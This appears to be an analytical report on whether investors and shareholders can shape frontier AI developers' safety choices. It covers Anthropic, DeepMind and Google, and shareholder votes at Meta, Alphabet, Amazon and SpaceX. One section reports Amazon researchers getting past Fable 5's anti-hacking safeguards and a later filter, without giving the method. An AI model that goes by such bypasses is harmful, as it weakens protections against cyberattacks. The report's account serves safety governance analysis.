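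A few smaller investors spoke openly to Mathews (2026) for *Anthropic’s investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, and they disagreed with one another. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap "did not agree" with Anthropic's position. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected it but thought the company had to be realistic about what America's adversaries were building. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the business, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it didn't help. Alberto Emprin of 3LB Seed Capital had already published an article supporting Amodei.

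Accounts of what the large investors did in private come from unnamed people. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two who said that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, declined to take Anthropic's side when the subject came up in a meeting with Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth. One investor said they had kept quiet to avoid inflaming the dispute, and another said Anthropic had asked them to stay quiet. Investors' lack of public support is therefore weak evidence that they opposed the company.

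Reuters' sources said that Amodei discussed the dispute with Jassy and other backers, that the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives, and that some investors approached people they knew in the administration. The investors mainly wanted to prevent a ban on Anthropic's technology at Pentagon contractors. Some complained that Amodei had antagonised officials, and one person called it "an ego and diplomacy problem".

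These accounts describe pressure for a settlement but no threat to withhold money. Some of the criticism concerned how Amodei had handled the officials. Some investors recognised that he could not appear to give in without alienating employees and customers who admired his stand, so employees' support for it limited what investors could ask for.

Anthropic kept its restrictions and the government made the designation, but the investors' fears about the business largely did not come true. According to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026), Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion before the dispute to $965 billion by June, and on 27 August a federal court ruled that the designation was unlawful retaliation. An investor who had urged Amodei to give way would have a weaker case in a future dispute.

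### DeepMind, with a single owner

Anthropic could disappoint some investors because it had about 270 others, whereas DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, has had only one owner since Google bought it in 2014.

DeepMind's founders tried to protect its independence before they sold the company. 9to5Google, drawing on a profile in The Economist's 1843 magazine, describes a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. It was meant to prevent Google from unilaterally taking control of DeepMind's intellectual property, and to give an ethics board sole control of any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created.

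DeepMind then spent years negotiating for more legal autonomy. One of its proposals, which Google rejected, was a structure like a nonprofit's, according to TechYes' *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, a summary of Wall Street Journal reporting. In April 2021 Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, told staff that the effort was over. Fudzilla (2021) reported that an ethics board made up mainly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's work. The board's members included Mustafa Suleyman, a DeepMind co-founder who had moved to Google, and DeepMind's chief operating officer was due to join.

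DeepMind had little to bargain with. Google owned all of it, covered its large losses and supplied its computing power, so the founders could not turn to another investor. They could have threatened to leave, but Google would have kept the laboratory and its work. Google also had no obvious reason to give up control of a company it had already bought.

DeepMind has since moved closer to its owner, Alphabet. In August 2026 Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs DeepMind and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, who told staff "We have to accelerate all this work", according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). An engineer told Fortune (2026) that reporting lines had been moving away from Hassabis for some time. Google denied that power was shifting to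 its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep its research autonomy. Hassabis may also have wanted the change. The Decoder's *Deepmind's talent drain likely comes down to chip shortages* cites a report that nobody forced him out and that he had found management unfulfilling.

A sole owner also decides who gets its chips. The Decoder reports that many DeepMind researchers are frustrated by their limited access to Google's processors, while Google's cloud business sells the same chips to Anthropic. Several prominent DeepMind scientists, including the Nobel laureate John Jumper, have left for Anthropic. Google makes money from Anthropic as a supplier and shareholder, so it still profits to some extent when DeepMind loses people to Anthropic.

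Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, also chose to leave. He is starting a public benefit corporation, Discovery Loop, with Google as an investor and cloud provider. Dean told The New York Times that the new company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interests. He evidently expected more freedom with Google as a backer than as an owner.

Full ownership does not necessarily make a backer push for speed. Google could hold back a dangerous DeepMind model without persuading another shareholder, and it has a huge existing business to protect. But DeepMind's caution now depends on what Google wants, a dependence its founders had tried to avoid.

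### Amazon's warning about Fable 5

Anthropic released its Fable 5 model on 9 June 2026 with safeguards against its use for hacking. Amazon's researchers found a way around them and told Anthropic. On 11 June Jassy mentioned the problem during a White House call about something else, and officials referred him to the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's.

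The next day the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. It restored general access to Fable 5 on 1 July, after adding a filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases.

Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, raised a safety concern and Anthropic changed its model, but it is doubtful that Amazon used its leverage as an investor. Its non-voting shares gave it no power to stop the release. Its private warning did not lead Anthropic to withdraw the model either, although Anthropic had only a day or two to respond before the government became involved. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused a request to fix the problem or take the model down. Anthropic maintained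 that the problem was narrow.

Amazon's aims are also unclear. It may have tested the model on its own initiative or because the government asked for its views (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon*, 2026). Other technology leaders also raised concerns about Anthropic's models that week (Reuters, *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown*, 2026). Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls. Amazon stood to lose a lot from them as a shareholder, but it also sells competing AI and runs computer systems that hackers might attack.

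The gain in safety was probably small. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that several weaker models could find the same software flaws, and that the new filter blocks harmless requests more often. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, though government researchers agreed that its safeguards were very strong.

A more lasting result may be the standard that Anthropic began drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging such bypasses. It would score each bypass on how much capability it gives an attacker, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. An agreed score could give a backer grounds to ask a company to act before anyone calls the government.

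### Which investors have reason to be cautious?

Investors who paid high prices for stakes in AI companies have a financial reason to favour speed. PitchBook (2026) calculated that a $965 billion valuation for Anthropic required yearly revenue of $345–450 billion by 2030. The company's revenue was running at about $47 billion a year when Augment examined its finances, so it would have to grow roughly seven to tenfold. Investors who need that growth would lose money from a long pause even if nothing went wrong.

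Shareholders also have limited liability. If a model causes $500 billion of damage, an investor with $10 billion in the developer can usually lose no more than $10 billion, while other people bear the rest.

But some investors own many of the things that a serious accident would damage. Suppose releasing a model early would raise a developer's value by 10%, but would carry a 1% chance of a disaster that made the developer worthless and cut the value of other companies by a fifth. Two funds each own $10 billion of the developer. One owns nothing else, and the other also has $1 trillion spread across the economy.

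| Average effect of releasing early | Fund with only the AI stake | Fund that also owns $1 trillion of other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Gain on the developer | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Loss on the developer | $0.1 billion | $0.1 billion |
| Loss on other companies | None | $2 billion |
| Total | Gain of $0.9 billion | Loss of $1.1 billion |

With these invented numbers, the first fund should want the release and the second should oppose it. In practice nobody knows the probability of a disaster, and the second fund gains from a delay only if no competitor releases an equally dangerous model. The second fund would do better to press for delay at all the developers it owns shares in, or to support regulation.

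Concern for reputation can also push investors towards caution. One early Anthropic investor told Mathews that large language models would never succeed unless people could trust them. This gives investors a reason to want safeguards that customers notice, such as protection against data leaks. It gives them less reason to address risks that customers do not see, or that would appear only after the investors had sold their stakes.

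Before its listing, Anthropic warned buyers that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Investors still bought about $81 billion of stock in the public offering. They may have doubted the warning, or reasoned that the danger would exist whether or not they bought. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down the danger and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If so, the company probably expected investors to prefer that.

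Investors with wide holdings have good reason to favor caution, but there is little sign of them acting on it at frontier developers. The investors with the most influence over funding terms have tended to have large, concentrated stakes or chips to sell. Amazon's warning suggests that a supplier's other businesses can sometimes make it cautious, even at the expense of its stake.

### Why a popular company can ignore one investor

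An investor's threat to withhold money works only if the company cannot easily get the money elsewhere. Suppose a company wants to raise $30 billion and investors offer $60 billion, including $5 billion from one investor on condition that the company delays its next model. The company can turn that investor down and still have $55 billion on offer. Investors who wanted the delay would together have to withhold more than $30 billion to leave the company short.

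Investors who agreed to demand a safeguard would be tempted to break ranks, because each would like the others to hold out for it while it bought the shares itself. In 2024 OpenAI was popular enough to ask its investors not to fund its rivals, according to ITPro's *OpenAI just raised $6.6bn in funding, but it drove a hard bargain*. Yet investors in the same round had won the right to renegotiate if OpenAI failed to restructure. Even a popular company can accept a condition that nearly all its investors want, especially one its managers like.

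SoftBank was harder to ignore in 2025 because it was supplying three-quarters of a $40 billion round. Anthropic is now in a much stronger position. It had $131 billion in October and expected to keep about $117 billion more from the listing. The total is more than three times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the 12 months from the end of September. It will need more money later, but no single investor can cause it a cash crisis this winter.

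An AI company would find it harder to replace a backer's chips than its cash. Anthropic has spread its orders among Amazon, Google and Broadcom, and SpaceX, but Amazon was still its main cloud provider and training partner when Anthropic announced its most recent private funding round. If Amazon refused to run a large training job until Anthropic improved its safeguards, Anthropic might need months to move the work elsewhere. But Amazon would lose revenue from those chips while it waited, and Anthropic's other suppliers would have a strong incentive to offer Anthropic their own chips.

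## Can public shareholders outvote the founders?

Public shareholders cannot outvote the founders of Meta, Alphabet or SpaceX, the owner of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, because the founders of each company hold most of the votes while owning less than half of the shares. But proposals about AI fail mainly because too few other shareholders support them. By the available estimates for 2026, none would have passed at Meta or Alphabet even without the founders' votes, and none passed at Amazon, which has no controlling founder.

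### How a proposal reaches the ballot

Shareholders of a listed US company elect its directors, approve its auditor and cast an advisory vote on executive pay. They also vote on some large transactions and changes to the charter. They do not normally vote on budgets, products or the release of an AI model.

A federal regulation, Rule 14a-8, lets public shareholders raise other subjects. As Ballotpedia explains, investors who own enough stock can require a company to put their proposal to a vote at its annual meeting. They need to have held $2,000 of stock for three years, or $25,000 for one. Most proposals are only advisory, so a board can lawfully ignore one even if it wins.

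Companies can omit a shareholder proposal on certain grounds, such as that it concerns their ordinary business. A request to delay a particular model might well qualify. Companies used to ask staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for a "no-action letter", in which the staff said they would not recommend enforcement if the company omitted the proposal. These letters were not binding, but they strongly influenced which proposals reached a vote, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

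The SEC has withdrawn in stages from reviewing companies' requests to exclude shareholder proposals. In February 2025 its staff issued guidance that gave companies more room to exclude proposals as ordinary business or as economically irrelevant. Requests then rose sharply, which DLA Piper's *SEC signals potentially significant changes to Rule 14a-8 shareholder proposal process* (2025) tentatively links to the guidance. The staff stopped answering most requests in November 2025 and all of them in August 2026, according to Deloitte's *SEC Releases Updated Statement on Exclusion of Shareholder Proposals Under Rule 14a-8* (2026). Between those dates, the president ordered the SEC to consider revising or rescinding its shareholder proposal rules, as Farkas, Rosner and colleagues (2026) report in *SEC Reshapes Shareholder Proposal Review*.

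On 16 September 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish Rule 14a-8. *Rescission of Rule 14a-8's Federal Regulation of Shareholder Proposals* (SEC, 2026) argues that the rule exceeds the agency's legal powers, and that state law and companies' own documents should decide what shareholders may propose. An investor might still be able to raise a proposal at the meeting itself, but a related change in the same document would make it harder to pass. Management could more often cast the votes of shareholders who had returned a voting form before the meeting, unless they had opted out.

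Amazon's record shows how much the staff's review mattered. According to *A Look at 2026 Big Tech Shareholder Proposals* (2026) by Glass Lewis, which advises investors on how to vote, Amazon tried to exclude 12 proposals in 2025. The staff agreed in five cases, investors withdrew three proposals, and the other four went to a vote. In 2026, with no staff review, Amazon sought to exclude seven, and none went to a vote. Glass Lewis found that Alphabet and Meta were much less aggressive.

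Across the whole market, 334 shareholder proposals reached a vote in the year to June 2026, down from 627 two years earlier, according to McCarthy, Sasso and colleagues' *Season-end Summary of Shareholder Voting on 14a-8 Proposals*. *The 2026 Proxy Season* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) reports that only about 7% of those voted on in 2026 won a majority.

### The arithmetic of ten votes per share

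Suppose a company has 100 shares. The founder owns 13 that carry ten votes each, and other investors own 87 that carry one vote each. The founder has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60%. If the founder opposes a proposal and 60% of the outside votes support it, it receives 52.2 votes, or about 24% of the total. Even unanimous outside support would bring it to only about 40%.

If a founder owns a fraction s of the shares, with k votes each, and all other shares carry one vote, the founder holds ks / (ks + 1 − s) of the votes. With ten votes per share, the founder has a majority by owning more than one eleventh of the shares, or about 9.1%. The founder can therefore sell or give away a good deal of stock without losing control.

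Founders gain a further advantage when other investors do not vote. Mark Zuckerberg held 60.8% of Meta's votes in April 2026, according to Meta's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2026). On one AI proposal the following month, his shares would have made up about 69% of the votes for and against, based on the totals in Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026).

### Who controls the listed developers?

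| Company | Votes per share | Who has control |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Class A one, Class B ten | Zuckerberg, with 60.8% of the votes and about 13.5% of the shares |
| Alphabet | Class A one, Class B ten, Class C none | Larry Page with 27.4% and Sergey Brin with 25.3% |
| SpaceX | Class A one, Class B ten | Musk, with about 82.3% |
| Microsoft | One | No controlling shareholder |
| Amazon | One | No controlling shareholder |

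The figures for Alphabet come from *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Alphabet's founders have a majority only when they vote together. If one backed a proposal and the other opposed it, the proposal would pass with the support of roughly half the remaining votes. Alphabet is therefore the only one of the three companies where a disagreement between founders could let outside investors decide the result.

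Musk's position at SpaceX is much stronger. SpaceX acquired xAI in February 2026 and went public in June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put his share of the votes at 82.3% if the banks bought all the extra shares on offer, which SpaceX later confirmed they had. Class B holders elect a majority of the board, and only they can remove Musk as chief executive, chairman or director, so he can't be removed unless he votes against himself. Overseers of several large funds complained about this in a letter described by Fortune (2026).

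SpaceX is a Texas company, and a restrictive new rule there requires shareholders to own $1 million of stock or 3% of the company to force a vote, Sen, Kerber and McGee report. The $1 million requirement is 500 times the lowest federal threshold. SpaceX's bylaws also stop shareholders from suing as a class, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Maps Texas Strategy to Dodge Securities Class Actions*. Few investors with small losses would pay for a long case alone.

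Some investors prefer founder control. Joel Shulman, whose firm runs a fund invested in SpaceX, told Sen and colleagues that he would rather have Musk in control. Founder control has also become common among new technology companies. Lichtenberg reports that 15 of the 31 that listed in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders have since secured a narrow majority of the votes on most matters through a single Class F share.

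As at Anthropic, founder control at Meta can either protect a cautious decision or block one. Zuckerberg could cancel a dangerous model without fear of being voted out, unlike a chief executive at Microsoft or Amazon. But Meta's other shareholders cannot make him delay a model he wants to release.

### What shareholders asked about AI

Neither Alphabet nor Meta publishes votes by share class, so outside support can only be estimated. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* assumes that all the Class B shares voted against the proposals and removes them from the count. Mr. CorpGov's *Meta AGM Results* does the same with Zuckerberg's shares. Both estimates are upper limits, because actual outside support was lower if any of the removed shares abstained, were not voted or supported a proposal.

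| Company | Request | Total support | Estimated outside support, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Report on oversight of the data used to train AI | 12.3% in 2025, 12.2% in 2026 | 37.6% |
| Meta | Report on the same subject | 9.9% in 2025, 10.2% in 2026 | 32.9% |
| Alphabet | Report on risks from AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% in 2026 | 28.6% |
| Meta | Assess data protection in generative AI chatbots | 6.6% in 2026 | 21.3% |
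| Alphabet | Explain how it will meet climate commitments despite AI's energy use | 8.2% in 2025, 7.3% in 2026 | 22.6% |
| Meta | Same climate request | 6.9% in 2026 | 22.3% |
| Amazon | Same climate request | 20.1% in 2025, 18.4% in 2026 | No founder block to remove |
| Alphabet | Make the board's audit committee responsible for AI | 3.7% in 2026 | 11.5% |
| Alphabet | Report on water use in AI development | 1.5% in 2026 | 4.6% |

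The boards opposed all of these proposals, usually saying that existing policies or reports already covered the subject. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that all three companies gave this reason for opposing the climate request. GeekWire reported that Amazon's board also opposed a 2025 proposal for stronger oversight of AI's human rights risks, and that the proposal failed.

Investors seem to judge these requests on their merits. They were far more willing to ask for information about training data than to tell Alphabet's board which committee should oversee AI. An Amazon proposal for a worker-oriented AI advisory council won 0.001% support. Glass Lewis found that average support for AI proposals at the three companies fell from 21.4% in 2024 to 7.6% in 2026, although the mix of proposals also changed.

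By contrast, outside investors strongly support equal voting rights. A proposal for one vote per share received 31.1% of the vote at Alphabet, which implies that up to 96% of votes outside Class B were in favour. At Meta it received 26.5%, or an estimated 85% excluding Zuckerberg's votes. The founders' votes defeated these proposals, while the AI proposals would have failed by smaller margins without them.

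The size of a defeat still matters, because a company can normally exclude a proposal that shareholders have voted on twice in five years if its latest result was below 15%. That percentage includes the founders' votes, so Alphabet and Meta could exclude the training-data proposal in 2027 even though as much as a third of outside votes supported it. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* predicts that the proposal will return, but 12.2% support is too low to guarantee that under the current rule.

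Michael Frerichs, the treasurer of Illinois, wanted Meta to report vote results by share class. Frerichs (2026) urged other investors to support this in a notice filed with the SEC, a channel the commission now proposes to close. The proposal received 20.1% of the vote, so outside investors still have to estimate how outside shareholders voted.

### Selling shares instead

An investor who dislikes a company's conduct can sell its shares, but someone else buys them and the company keeps all its cash, chips and staff. Selling hurts the company mainly if it lowers the share price enough to make new capital more expensive. By contrast, an investor who can refuse new money to a private developer can bargain over the terms before paying.

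In *The Impact of Impact Investing* (2021), Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated how much divestment raises the targeted companies' cost of capital. In their model, the effect depends on how much of all investors' wealth avoids those companies, how large the companies are in the market, and how closely their shares move with other companies' shares. Using data on existing socially conscious funds, they found an increase of about 0.004 percentage points. Socially conscious investors would need to hold more than 80% of all investors' wealth to raise the cost of capital by one percentage point.

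A simple version of the calculation shows why the effect is so small. Let M be the return investors expect from the stock market above that of a safe investment, f the fraction of wealth that divests, d the targeted companies' share of the market, and ρ the correlation between their returns and those of other companies. If the targeted shares are about as volatile as the market, their required return rises by roughly:

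M × d × (1 − ρ²) × f / (1 − f)

Suppose M is 6%, investors with a tenth of all wealth sell, AI companies make up a fifth of the market, and the correlation is 0.8. The required return rises by about 0.05 percentage points. For a $10 billion data centre funded by new shares, this would add about $5 million a year to the return investors require, which is unlikely to stop a company from building it.

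The effect of selling a company's shares depends on how willing other investors are to buy them. Those investors need little extra return to hold more of the shares if the risks are much the same as in the rest of their portfolio. Selling would have more effect if AI share prices moved very differently from other share prices, or if most investors avoided AI shares. It could also hurt a company that pays its researchers in stock, since a lower share price reduces the value of their pay.

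### When voting works better

*Exit versus Voice* (2022), by Eleonora Broccardo, Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, compares voting with selling shares and boycotts. Its main result is that if most investors care even slightly about other people, voting leads companies to the choice that is best for society. Selling does so only if everyone cares a great deal. If most investors are entirely selfish, selling works better than voting, but usually neither is enough to produce that choice.

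Suppose a safeguard would cost an AI company $1 billion in profit and prevent $3 billion of harm to the public. A small shareholder who owns a millionth of the company would lose $1,000, while other people would gain about $2 billion, net of the other shareholders' losses. If the small shareholder values a dollar to someone else at only one cent, that gain counts for $20 million, so they would easily vote yes. A founder with 13% of the shares would lose $130 million. At the same one cent per dollar, the gain to others would count for only about $21 million, so the founder would vote no. The founder would have to value a dollar to someone else at more than six cents to vote yes.

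The model assumes that shareholders vote as if their own vote will decide the result, that the majority wins, and that the company carries out the result. The second assumption fails when a founder controls the vote, because the shareholder with the most to lose then makes the decision. The third fails for advisory proposals, even at Amazon or Microsoft, because the company can ignore them. Many people also own shares through funds whose managers vote for them, and those managers may put returns ahead of their clients' other wishes.

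Investors who care about AI risk therefore have little influence at Meta or SpaceX. Voting would in theory work better than selling, but one person controls the result at each company, and selling has little effect because others will buy the shares. At Amazon and Microsoft they would do better to keep their shares and try to persuade the large funds.

### Can a losing vote change anything?

The best argument for shareholder proposals is that they can influence a company without passing. Bloomberg Government's *SEC Suspicion of Shareholder Proposals Hurts Corporate Democracy* defends them as a cheaper way to tell directors something specific than a campaign to replace the board. A company may agree to publish information in exchange for an investor withdrawing a proposal, and such deals never appear in the voting results. The three withdrawals at Amazon in 2025 may have resulted from such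 deals, but Glass Lewis does not give the reasons.

The most promising case of a shareholder proposal influencing a company is at Alphabet, which created a board committee for risk and compliance in October 2025 and then cited it as a reason to reject the 2026 proposal on AI oversight. The committee probably came from a shareholder lawsuit, though. Earlier in 2025, Alphabet had agreed to set up such a committee to settle a suit in which shareholders accused its leaders of exposing it to antitrust penalties. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* describes the AI proposal as the only one that moved the company, even before the vote, but the settlement makes that doubtful.

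Little evidence suggests that the other AI proposals won the disclosure they sought. The National Legal and Policy Center, a conservative group, submitted its training-data proposal to both Alphabet and Meta again in 2026, so the 2025 votes had evidently not satisfied it. None of the three companies is known to have changed its policy because of the 2026 votes.

Regulators could use a large protest vote as evidence that a problem is serious, but they acted on chatbots before shareholders did. The US Federal Trade Commission demanded information about AI companions from Meta, Alphabet and other companies in September 2025, eight months before Meta's shareholders voted on chatbots and data protection.

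Founder control makes directors' seats very safe, though directors may still care about their reputations. Mr. CorpGov estimates that John Elkann, a Meta director who missed roughly a quarter or more of his meetings, won 44.6% of the votes other than Zuckerberg's. Including Zuckerberg's votes, he officially won 82.7% and stayed on the board.

No public evidence shows that a shareholder vote has changed a decision to build or release an AI model. The proposals on the 2026 ballots at Alphabet and Meta mostly asked for reports. None asked the company to delay, withhold or stop training a model, so they did not directly test whether a vote could change such a decision. Investors also spoke privately to Meta's managers about AI, which might have had some effect that outsiders cannot see. But nobody has produced evidence of investor influence like the evidence of employee influence at OpenAI, where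 Greg Brockman told staff in writing that their distress was a reason to stop donating.
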